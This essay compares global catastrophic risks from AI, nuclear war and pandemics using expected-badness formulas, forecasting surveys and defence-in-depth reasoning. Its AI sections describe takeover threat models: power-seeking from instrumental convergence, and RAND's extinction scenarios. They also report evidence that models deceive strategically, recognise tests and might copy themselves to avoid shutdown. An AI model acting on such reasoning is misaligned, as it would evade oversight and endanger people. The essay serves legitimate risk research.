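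The usual argument for expecting such behaviour is "instrumental convergence". A system can usually pursue its goal better, whatever the goal is, if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. It could therefore seek power without hating people or valuing power for its own sake. Hadshar summarizes related reasons given by participants in the 2022 tournament. AI systems might attack first to prevent a shutdown, use up resources that people need, or change the environment in ways that make the Earth uninhabitable. They might also fight one another, with humans dying as a side effect.

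Other participants doubted that AI could or would do this. Killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and millions of people live in remote places where an AI system would gain little by attacking them. People would defend themselves, and other AI systems could help them. Regulators might keep AI away from critical infrastructure. Some participants also thought AI systems would have no ill intent, or would look for resources in space instead of on Earth.

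These objections lower the probabilities of different outcomes. The cost of reaching remote villages is a good reason to think extinction unlikely, but a weaker reason to think a takeover unlikely, since conquerors have ruled countries without visiting every village. An AI system that left Earth alone and took the resources of space would spare everyone alive and still greatly reduce what humanity could become. Strong defences and restrictions on what AI controls make both extinction and a takeover less likely. The absence of ill intent is less reassuring, because instrumental convergence doesn't require ill intent.

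### RAND's study of extinction

Three researchers at RAND, an American research organization, examined the practical difficulties of AI causing human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widespread, and then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

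They considered three methods:

- **Nuclear weapons.** The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but using all of them would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI system chose the most flammable targets, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but an AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
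- **Climate manipulation.** Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and persist for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual production of plastic, could leave nowhere habitable.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND study's conclusions. The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out extinction from pathogens or determine whether it was likely. They regarded climate manipulation as a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

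None of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people until it was too late. It would also have to keep running without people. This is especially demanding because power stations and data centres would fail as their workers died, before the system had completed the hardest part of the plan, finding the last survivors.

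The study gives good reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction quickly, but it has little bearing on T. An AI system that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive and under control. Once in control, it could build machines to replace them, and extinction could follow much later without the secrecy and speed that RAND thought necessary. The study also covers only three methods, which leaves out any that people haven't thought of. RAND notes that a capable attacker would probably combine methods, for example using nuclear weapons against places where people had survived a pathogen.

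### Pandemics and wars that AI causes

Counting a pathogen released by an AI system under both AI and engineered pandemics inflates the total. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and engineered pathogens have a 1% chance, and that both figures include a 0.5% chance of a pathogen released by AI. The chance of a catastrophe from these causes is then about 2.5%, not 3%. If q is 20% for the overlapping event, D is 2 billion and the bonus is 100 billion, counting that event twice would add 116 million to the total.

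AI could also contribute less directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering, lists several ways AI might cause or worsen a war. AI could speed up weapons development and convince rival powers that the winner will take everything, or it could enable new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Automated systems might also miscalculate and cause an unintended escalation.

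If any contribution from AI were enough to make a catastrophe an AI catastrophe, almost every catastrophe might eventually count as one. In the 2026 survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought that the main dangers unrelated to AI remain substantial. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if it progresses rapidly by 2030, and about 30% if it progresses slowly.

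A reasonable rule is to classify a catastrophe by who or what directs it. If an AI system outside human control directs it, it counts as an AI catastrophe. If people direct it, or nobody does, it counts as whatever kind of disaster does the damage. This rule suits the formula because q depends heavily on whether anything continues to act against the survivors.

| Event | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
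| Terrorists make a pathogen with advice from an AI system | Engineered pandemic | People choose the aim and the targets |
| An automated warning system raises a false alarm that leads to nuclear war | Nuclear war | Nothing pursues the survivors afterwards |
| An AI system outside human control releases a pathogen | AI | It could continue to attack survivors |
| An AI system tricks a government into a nuclear attack so that it can seize power | AI | It could prevent survivors from regaining control |
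| A dictator uses AI to make their rule permanent | Permanent dictatorship | A person remains in control |

The AI category understates AI's full effect on risk because the rule leaves out disasters in which people use AI as a tool. To measure the full effect, one would compare the total risk in worlds with more advanced AI to that in worlds with less advanced AI. Each event should still appear only once in each total.

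### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were experts whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

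Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below 1 million. Participants also estimated the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100.

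| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years | 32% | 1% |

The final forecasts of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of about 167. Dividing them by the forecasts in the last row shows roughly where the disagreement lies. The concerned group thought deaths on that scale 32 times as likely. The ratio of existential catastrophe to mass death was about 62% for them and 12% for the sceptics, a further difference of about five times. Both groups therefore expected many survivors to recover in some cases, and they disagreed more about whether billions would die at all. (These are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide, and the threshold of 60% is much higher than the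 tournament's 10%.)

The sceptics and the concerned participants largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

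Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy, and the sceptics gave 30%. This suggests that part of the difference in P comes from the 2100 deadline. A bonus based on a very long future would still give considerable weight to a catastrophe in 2450.

Both groups also looked for "cruxes", questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group paid more attention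 to progress in making AI systems safe.

This reflected a more general disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that humans, as a more intelligent species, drove many large animals to extinction. One commenter thought it was a bad sign for the concerned group that capable forecasters had studied its arguments for weeks without being persuaded. Another replied that these forecasters had earned their track records on political questions that were settled within months, and that several concerned participants had records at least as good.

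The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so neither median represents experts in general. Ryan estimated that their definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeovers, because he thought the economy would usually grow and some people would survive. The organisers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but couldn't find a clear test for the loss of humanity's potential. Their advisers among the concerned experts had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

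### Evidence and forecasts in 2026

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts helped produce, treats loss of control as a serious but uncertain risk. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the report, AI systems would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down for this to happen. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's assessment in February 2026 was that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. That assessment may already be out of date.

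Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also warn that AI models have become more likely to recognize when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests could hide a dangerous ability until after its release. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence for a low P than it would be if models couldn't recognize tests.

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, asking whether each experiment measured the right thing, covered it fully and would apply outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This is a judgment about the evidence, not a probability, so it doesn't imply a low value of T.

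They found weakly plausible evidence that AI systems deceive people strategically, and it came from more experiments than the evidence for any other property. Evidence for persuasion and for unintended goals was also weakly plausible, but limited. The only two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves without help had conflicting results. Even a system that could copy itself would be far from running power stations and data centres without people, which is one of RAND's requirements for extinction.

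No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world. For the most dangerous abilities, this may never change, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape might let it escape. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025. It rated AI systems' awareness of whether they are being tested or in real use, along with other kinds of self-knowledge, as weakly implausible, but newer observations by Bengio and colleagues suggest otherwise. It also doesn't cover the evidence on losing control by gradually delegating decisions to AI.

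Recent forecasts are clearer about catastrophe than about what follows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Forecasters thought faster progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before a disaster killed 10% of humanity.

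The published results give no matching figure for extinction or for a takeover with survivors. If q were still about 25%, as the AI experts implied in 2022, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. Assuming a constant q is a strong assumption, because more capable systems could presumably reach survivors and keep control of them more easily.

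Even so, the comparison with nuclear war depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. With D at 2 billion and no bonus, AI's expected badness is 70 million deaths if progress is slow and 350 million if it is rapid, compared with 84 million for nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures. Raising D for nuclear war to 4 billion, to allow for famine, would increase its expected badness only to about 163 million. This comparison combines forecasts from different groups and years, and it leaves out takeovers that kill fewer than 10% of people.

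Higher probabilities in other surveys often refer to much smaller disasters. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM. But their definition of catastrophe included any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as severe damage to democracy or privacy. The threshold for P used here is 800 times higher than a million deaths, and a financial loss need not kill anyone.

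## How prevention, response and resilience change expected badness

The estimates so far describe each risk as it stands, but people who compare risks usually want to reduce them. People could defend against an engineered virus at several points. Laboratories could follow stricter safety rules so that it never escapes, health agencies could contain the outbreak while it is small, and isolated communities could survive even if it killed most of the world. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) call these layers of defence prevention, response and resilience. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response makes it less likely to become global, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction.

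### How catastrophes get past each layer

The best way to prevent a catastrophe depends on who would cause it, what they know and what they intend. A small group might not realize that a new technology is dangerous, might know the danger and have an accident, or might want to do harm. Large populations can cause damage unknowingly, as people did for decades by burning fossil fuels. They can also know about the damage but fail to cooperate to stop it, or go to war. Safety rules and compulsory insurance could make laboratory accidents rarer, but they would not stop a terrorist.

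How much a response can help depends on how the damage grows. An epidemic grows in many steps, so there are many chances to stop it, and acting early prevents far more harm than acting late. If cases double every week, containing an outbreak four weeks earlier means one-sixteenth as many cases. A few people's decisions can greatly escalate a nuclear war, so there are fewer chances to intervene, although blocking even one of those decisions could prevent most of the damage. A large asteroid impact affects the whole world almost at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn that a disaster can disable the response to it, for example if the plan for a power failure is stored on a computer.

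Resilience fails if the catastrophe reaches everyone or leaves the survivors unable to last. The table adapts five of their examples:

| Event | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it could end humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | A small group intends harm | It spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere they live |
| An asteroid strikes the Earth | Nobody causes it | Its effects are global almost immediately | Dust blocks sunlight and crops fail for years |
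| A false alarm leads to nuclear war | An accident | A few people can launch many weapons | A nuclear winter prevents farming |
| A conventional war turns nuclear | A deliberate conflict | A few people can launch many weapons | Survivors never rebuild, and a later disaster kills them |
| An AI system rapidly improves itself | Its developers don't foresee the danger | A single advance makes it very powerful | It kills people to stop them interfering |

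Both wars in the table involve nuclear weapons, but they call for different measures. Better warning systems and emergency food would help with the first war, while diplomacy and rebuilding aid would matter more for the second.

### The product rule

To cause extinction, a risk has to get past all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore write its probability as a product:

extinction probability = c × g × e

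- c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe in a given period.
- g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, if it happens.
- e is the chance that it causes extinction, if it becomes global.

(This c has nothing to do with the share of the future lost, which an earlier formula also called c.)

For global catastrophes, c × g equals P. The last factor, e, corresponds to the existential share q, but e covers only extinction, so q is higher than e if some survivors could permanently lose their future. In the worked example, P was 4% and q was 2%. If c and g are both 20% and every existential outcome is an extinction, the extinction probability is 20% × 20% × 2%, or 0.08%.

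Halving any one of the three factors halves the product, so the effect of reducing a factor depends on the proportional change. Lowering e by one percentage point, from 2% to 1%, halves the extinction probability, while the same reduction in c, from 20% to 19%, lowers it by only a twentieth. Factors close to 100% are often hard to halve. For instance, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food than on trying to contain the damage.

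Large budgets should usually cover all three layers because each layer gets harder to improve as more is spent on it. Suppose that halving the chance that a catastrophe gets past a layer costs $1 billion the first time and $2 billion the second. Spending $3 billion on one layer cuts the extinction probability to a quarter of its original level, but spending $1 billion on each layer cuts it to an eighth. A small budget should all go to one layer if that layer is cheaper to improve than the others, since $1 billion pays for only one halving.

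### Averted extinctions are still catastrophes

The layers are equal under the product rule because it covers only extinctions. Expected badness also includes catastrophes with survivors, and resilience adds to their number, as noted in the 2021 post that introduced the rectangles. If a seed store or a shelter saves humanity from extinction, the catastrophe still happens. It is likely to be among the worst non-existential catastrophes, so it raises their average death toll.

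In the worked example with a bonus of 100 billion, total expected badness was 125.6 million death-equivalents. Halving P halves this to 62.8 million. Halving q reduces the chance of extinction to 0.04%, which contributes 43.2 million, and leaves the 39.2 million from ordinary catastrophes unchanged. It also adds a 0.04% chance of a catastrophe that would have caused extinction but now leaves survivors. If such a catastrophe kills 7 billion people, it contributes another 2.8 million, for a total of 85.2 million.

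| Bonus (B) | No measure | Halve P | Halve q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.6 million | 22.8 million | 45.2 million |
| 100 billion | 125.6 million | 62.8 million | 85.2 million |
| 10 trillion | 8.05 billion | 4.02 billion | 4.05 billion |

Halving P is better than halving q by 22.4 million in every row, because it prevents half of the ordinary catastrophes, which saves 19.6 million, and avoids the 2.8 million from the converted cases. With no bonus, halving q achieves almost nothing, because it only saves 1 billion people from a disaster that still kills the other 7 billion. As the bonus grows, the 22.4 million becomes a smaller part of the total.

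Dividing P into c and g also shows a difference between prevention and response, because a contained catastrophe can still kill many people. With c and g both at 20%, the chance of a catastrophe that never becomes global is 16%. If such catastrophes kill 50 million people on average, they add 8 million to the total, bringing it to 133.6 million. Halving c cuts this to 66.8 million. Halving g stops half of the global catastrophes before they become global, but if each of those still kills 200 million people, the total is 74.8 million. Halving e leaves 93.2 million.

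The table assumes that humanity recovers fully in the converted cases. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, distinguish recovery from "survival without recovery", in which people live on in a diminished state until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. They consider this loss comparable to, though not quite as large as, the loss from extinction. If the converted cases lose half of the future's value on average, halving q leaves 105.2 million at a bonus of 100 billion, and about 6 billion at a bonus of 10 trillion. The advantage of halving P then grows with the bonus instead of becoming negligible. Resilience measures are therefore much more valuable if they help people rebuild as well as survive.

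### An argument for the earlier layers

In the forum post *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Vasco Grilo reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He suspects that prevention should get the most money, response less, and resilience the least.

Grilo measures severity by dividing the population at the start of a year by the population at the end. The ratio is 10 if 90% of people die and 1,000 if 99.9% die. He assumes that the value of saving a life increases in proportion to this ratio, so a life saved is worth more when fewer people are left. The idea comes from Carl Shulman's example of saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when there were perhaps 7 million people. The child would have been a far larger fraction of the population than a child is today, so saving them would have sped up humanity's growth slightly more. Shulman calculated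 that reaching today's population 1/500,000 of a year earlier is worth about 14,000 years of life.

Grilo also assumes that saving a life costs the same at every ratio and the ratios follow a power law. The chance of a ratio greater than R is then proportional to R^(−α), where α determines how quickly severe outcomes become rarer. The probability density, which is the probability per unit of the ratio, is proportional to R^(−α−1). Multiplying the density by the value of a life, which is proportional to R, gives a quantity proportional to R^(−α), which falls as catastrophes get worse.

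Grilo calculated an α of 0.153 from the superforecasters' figures of 9.05% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction. A life saved at a ratio of 1,000 is worth 1,000 times as much as in a normal year, but the probability density is about 2,900 times lower, so the product of the two is about 35% of its value in a normal year. With the experts' figures, it is 56%.

The problem is the use of density. Ratios from 1 to 2 include every year in which up to half of humanity dies. Ratios from 1,000 to 1,001 span the same width, but with 8 billion people at the start they include only years that end with between 7.992 million and 8 million people alive. No practical measure works only in such a narrow range. A commenter named Stan made this objection, which reverses Grilo's result. On Grilo's own assumptions, a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 is about 35% as likely as one between 1 and 10, and each life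 saved is worth 1,000 times as much. Saving a life in the more severe range is therefore worth about 350 times as much in expectation. It would be worth less than saving a life in the 1 to 10 range only if α were greater than 1.

Grilo replied that density is the right measure for comparing particular severities, but he accepted that it may be better to think of efforts to prevent war as preventing deaths within a range. His argument still holds for ranges if each life counts equally, because he takes α to be about 1.6 for war deaths. Wars that kill 10 to 100 people would then cause 251 times as many expected deaths as wars that kill 100,000 to 1 million. Stan doubted even this, because the record of the twentieth century suggested to him that preventing wars between great powers should have been the priority.

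Cotton-Barratt also replied to the post, objecting that a power law in this ratio makes extinction almost impossible by assumption, whereas the worst events may have causes that smaller ones don't, such as a powerful new technology. Grilo answered that very large wars are rarer than a power law predicts, but there are no data on catastrophes that kill most of humanity. Cotton-Barratt did agree that society should put more weight on prevention and response than his paper suggested, because it considered only extinction and people have other reasons to avoid disasters. The worked example supports this conclusion without relying on Grilo's power law.

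### Measures that reduce several risks

Some measures protect against many catastrophes at once. The 2021 post gave the example of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which could help people grow crops again no matter what had destroyed them. The vault is inside a mountain on a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. According to Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, it holds more than 1.4 million seed samples from 134 institutions, and the permafrost would keep them frozen even without power.

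The vault's main purpose is to store duplicates for other gene banks, according to *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, a paper from the Nordic gene bank that operates it. The only institution the paper records as having withdrawn seeds is an agricultural research centre that had to move its gene bank out of Syria because of the civil war. It used the seeds to rebuild its collections in Morocco and Lebanon. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* reports a deposit of 773 samples, Ukraine's first since Russia's full-scale invasion.

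The vault seems unlikely to reduce q by much. Survivors would have to reach the Arctic to get the seeds, and a packet contains about 500. If each seed produced 50 more at every harvest, survivors would have 62.5 million after three harvests, but they would need other food in the meantime. After a nuclear war, the main problem would be cold and darkness, which more seeds can't solve.

Food that doesn't depend on farming could help more in that situation. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how societies could produce more of this food if all farming suddenly stopped. The study assumes that the disaster leaves people and infrastructure unharmed, so increasing production would be harder after a real war. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* recommends "recovery kits" to help survivors rebuild faster and more fully. These are collections of essential knowledge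 about subjects such as farming, medicine and power generation.

Baum and Barrett think resilience helps with most global catastrophes. The exceptions are some takeovers by a superintelligent AI system and disasters that kill everyone immediately, such as a physics experiment that destroys the Earth. Some resilience measures help in more kinds of disaster than others. Spare capacity in supply chains would be useful in many disasters. Protecting the electricity grid from solar storms would also help against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon, but would do little in a pandemic.

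How much a measure gains from covering more risks depends on how likely those risks are. Suppose a food programme removes a tenth of the extinction risk from nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes. On the superforecasters' figures, this lowers the chance of extinction by 2100 by 0.009 percentage points, only about a fifth more than if it worked for nuclear war alone. Removing a tenth of the extinction risk from AI would lower it by 0.038 points, so a measure that covers several risks can be less valuable than one that covers a single larger risk. On Toby Ord's figures, a programme that worked for both nuclear war and pandemics would be 34 times as valuable as one that worked only for nuclear war, because he thinks engineered pandemics are much more dangerous.

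Measures that reduce one risk can also increase another. Baum and Barrett's main example is the decision whether to launch a superintelligent AI system. The system might help prevent other catastrophes if its goals were safe, but it could cause one if they weren't. The decision therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be without the system. A measure can also have opposing effects on a single risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment.

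Broad measures often have everyday benefits, which makes them easier to fund. People working to protect communities from natural hazards found that the communities often cared more about economic development, so the workers built protection into development projects. Baum and Barrett call this "mainstreaming" and recommend it for global catastrophes. The seed vault is a good example, since gene banks use it to protect their collections from wars, accidents and broken freezers.

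### When one catastrophe leads to another

The formula treats each risk separately, but one catastrophe can make another more likely or more deadly. A commenter on the 2021 post suggested that a pandemic and a nuclear war might each be survivable alone but very likely to end civilization together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. The airport was congested with flights diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport, so planes could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

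Suppose the risk in the worked example is a nuclear war. Imagine that 5% of such wars lead to a severe pandemic, because hospitals and governments have stopped working, and that the combination has a 30% chance of being existential. The other 95% of wars keep the original q of 2%. The overall q rises to 3.4%, and with a bonus of 100 billion, expected badness rises from 125.6 million to about 186 million. If better disease surveillance halved the chance of a pandemic after the war, it would lower the expected badness of nuclear war by about 30 million. An analyst who looked only at pandemics that start in peacetime would miss this benefit. (The combined catastrophe should count under only one of the two risks, as with a pathogen that an AI system releases.)

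Events that could never cause extinction alone can weaken defences against events that could. A regional war could make governments less willing to cooperate against a pandemic. Gradual changes can weaken defences too, such as countries becoming so specialized that few could manage without trade. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is better to work on such underlying factors or on particular risks.

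### The worst risk may not be the best to work on

A risk's total expected badness shows how much good it would do to eliminate the risk, which is rarely possible. Baum and Barrett propose comparing measures by how much each lowers the probability of a global catastrophe, divided by its cost. Their formula treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Using the reduction in expected badness instead accounts for differences in severity.

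The first section compared the worked example with a second risk that was less likely but more often existential. With a bonus of 100 billion, the second risk had an expected badness of 224 million, nearly twice as much as the first. Suppose that $1 billion would lower the probability of the first risk by 10% of its level, but the probability of the second by only 2%, because nobody has found a good way to prevent it:

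| | First risk | Second risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected badness | 125.6 million | 224 million |
| Reduction from spending $1 billion | 10% | 2% |
| Expected badness prevented | 12.6 million | 4.5 million |
| Cost per death-equivalent prevented | $80 | $223 |

The money does almost three times as much good if it is spent on the smaller risk. Spending it on the larger risk would be better only if it could reduce that risk by more than 5.6%.

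With a fixed budget, the most effective single measure may not belong in the best combination. Baum and Barrett compare this to packing a knapsack, where one large item can take the place of several smaller ones that are worth more together. Suppose a charity has $3 billion. It could spend everything on one measure that prevents 20 million expected death-equivalents, or it could buy two smaller measures, one that prevents 9 million for $1 billion and another that prevents 13 million for $2 billion. Together, the smaller measures prevent 22 million if they work on separate risks.

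When two measures address the same risk, their combined value is less than the sum of their separate values. In the worked example, halving q prevents 40.4 million death-equivalents if nobody has done anything else, but only 20.2 million if someone has already halved P. A charity choosing between prevention and resilience therefore needs to know what others are already funding.

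## Objections to ranking risks by expected badness

Suppose a charity can either save 1 million people for certain or lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With Bostrom's bonus of 10^16, the second option prevents 10 million expected death-equivalents, so it scores ten times as high under the formula. Yet choosing it would almost certainly achieve nothing, and a million people the charity could have saved would die.

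With a larger bonus B, a smaller reduction in extinction risk is enough to outweigh saving a million people. If B is 100 billion, the reduction must be more than about 1 in 108,000. If B is 10^16, the threshold is 1 in 10 billion, and at Bostrom's larger figure of 10^52 it is 1 in 10^46. Nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 10^46 from zero, so almost any project with some imaginable connection to human survival could take priority over saving a million people.

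### Tiny chances of enormous losses

An obvious response is to change the formula so that tiny probabilities can't dominate. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every way of doing this has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 99.9% × 99.9%, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting them. She makes 50,000 exchanges and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had a probability of less than 1 in 10^21 of working.

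Someone who thinks she should have accepted every exchange is "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because they would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something large enough. Someone who thinks she should have stopped is "timid", because at some point they would refuse a slightly riskier ticket no matter how many years it offered. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. "Better than" would then be non-transitive, and risks could not be ranked, since A could be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

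The expected-badness formula is reckless if B can grow without limit, but putting a ceiling on the value of the future makes it timid. If long-dead civilizations in distant galaxies had already brought the universe's total value close to the ceiling, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing, even though those civilizations have no connection to anyone on Earth. A ceiling also leads to extreme caution. Suppose one bet on a fair coin gives 10^10 happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails, and another gives 10^80 happy years for heads but one more second of misery for tails. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the ceiling, the first bet is better because the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years.

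Timid theories don't even avoid long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations lived equally well, but can't rule out that somebody forged the records. The government can choose a policy that benefits everyone alive if the records are genuine, or one that benefits a few people if they are forged. If the records are genuine, total value is already near the theory's upper limit, so benefiting everyone adds very little. The government might therefore do better to choose the second policy.

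Another way to be timid is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The simple version fails because people can divide any outcome into more specific ones that each fall below the threshold. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of the distribution, except to break ties. Even the repaired rule implies that creating one good life with a probability just above the threshold is at least as good as creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below it.

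Ignoring tiny probabilities would also change the comparison of major risks less than one might expect. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, far above any sensible threshold for ignoring a probability. If the threshold applies to outcomes, a charity that lowers this 1% very slightly still gets full credit for the reduction. If it applies to the difference each charity makes, a thousand charities could each lower the risk by one in 10 million and get no credit, even though together they lowered it by one in 10,000. According to a forum summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen makes the related argument that people can discount small probabilities and still give great weight to the far future.

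Recklessness has its own problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. Whatever the player wins, she would rather swap it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a similar gamble exists for every reckless theory, including theories that don't use expected values. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. A project with a 1 in 10^100 chance of letting humanity live happily forever would then be better than one certain to prevent a nuclear war.

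The best defense of expected badness is that its alternatives also have strange results, so strange results in extreme cases don't refute it. This defense doesn't justify using a bonus of 10^16 to choose between speculative projects, and respected thinkers also refuse to do so. The objection is much weaker against the ranking of AI, nuclear war and pandemics, because their probabilities of causing extinction are mostly not tiny and, on the superforecasters' figures, their order stops changing once the bonus reaches about 1 trillion.

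### When caution counts against survival

Expected badness treats a 1% chance of 100 deaths as being as bad as one certain death. Many people are risk-averse and give the worst outcomes more weight than expected badness does. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that such people may have reason to hasten extinction rather than prevent it.

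His argument uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. Pettigrew introduces it with a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take a 50% chance of seeing 100. The gamble has the higher expected number, but choosing the 49 seems perfectly reasonable. In Buchak's theory, a risk function R changes how much each outcome counts. An outcome's weight is R applied to the chance of getting an outcome at least that good, minus R applied to the chance of getting a better one. If R(x) = x^1.5, the 50% chance of seeing 100 species gets a weight of 0.5^1.5, or about 35%. The gamble is then worth about 35 species, which is less than the certain 49.

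Pettigrew applies this to four possible futures, measuring their value in years of extremely happy life. Both long futures last a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time. The last column gives the weights when R(x) = x^1.5:

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
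| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other three futures more likely in proportion. Its expected value is about 1 billion years of happy life, because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But risk aversion gives the miserable future almost five times as much weight as the long happy one. Given that weighting, the donation does more harm than good, and raising the chance of extinction would be better than doing nothing.

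Pettigrew argues that this may apply even to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. He imagines the leader of a group of roped-together hikers who must decide whether to risk a dangerous climb and can't ask the others. If some of them would rather turn back, she should probably do so, even if most would continue. Pettigrew concludes that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future generations probably will be too. He doesn't insist that anyone act on the conclusion, since many readers will see it as a reason to reject a premise.

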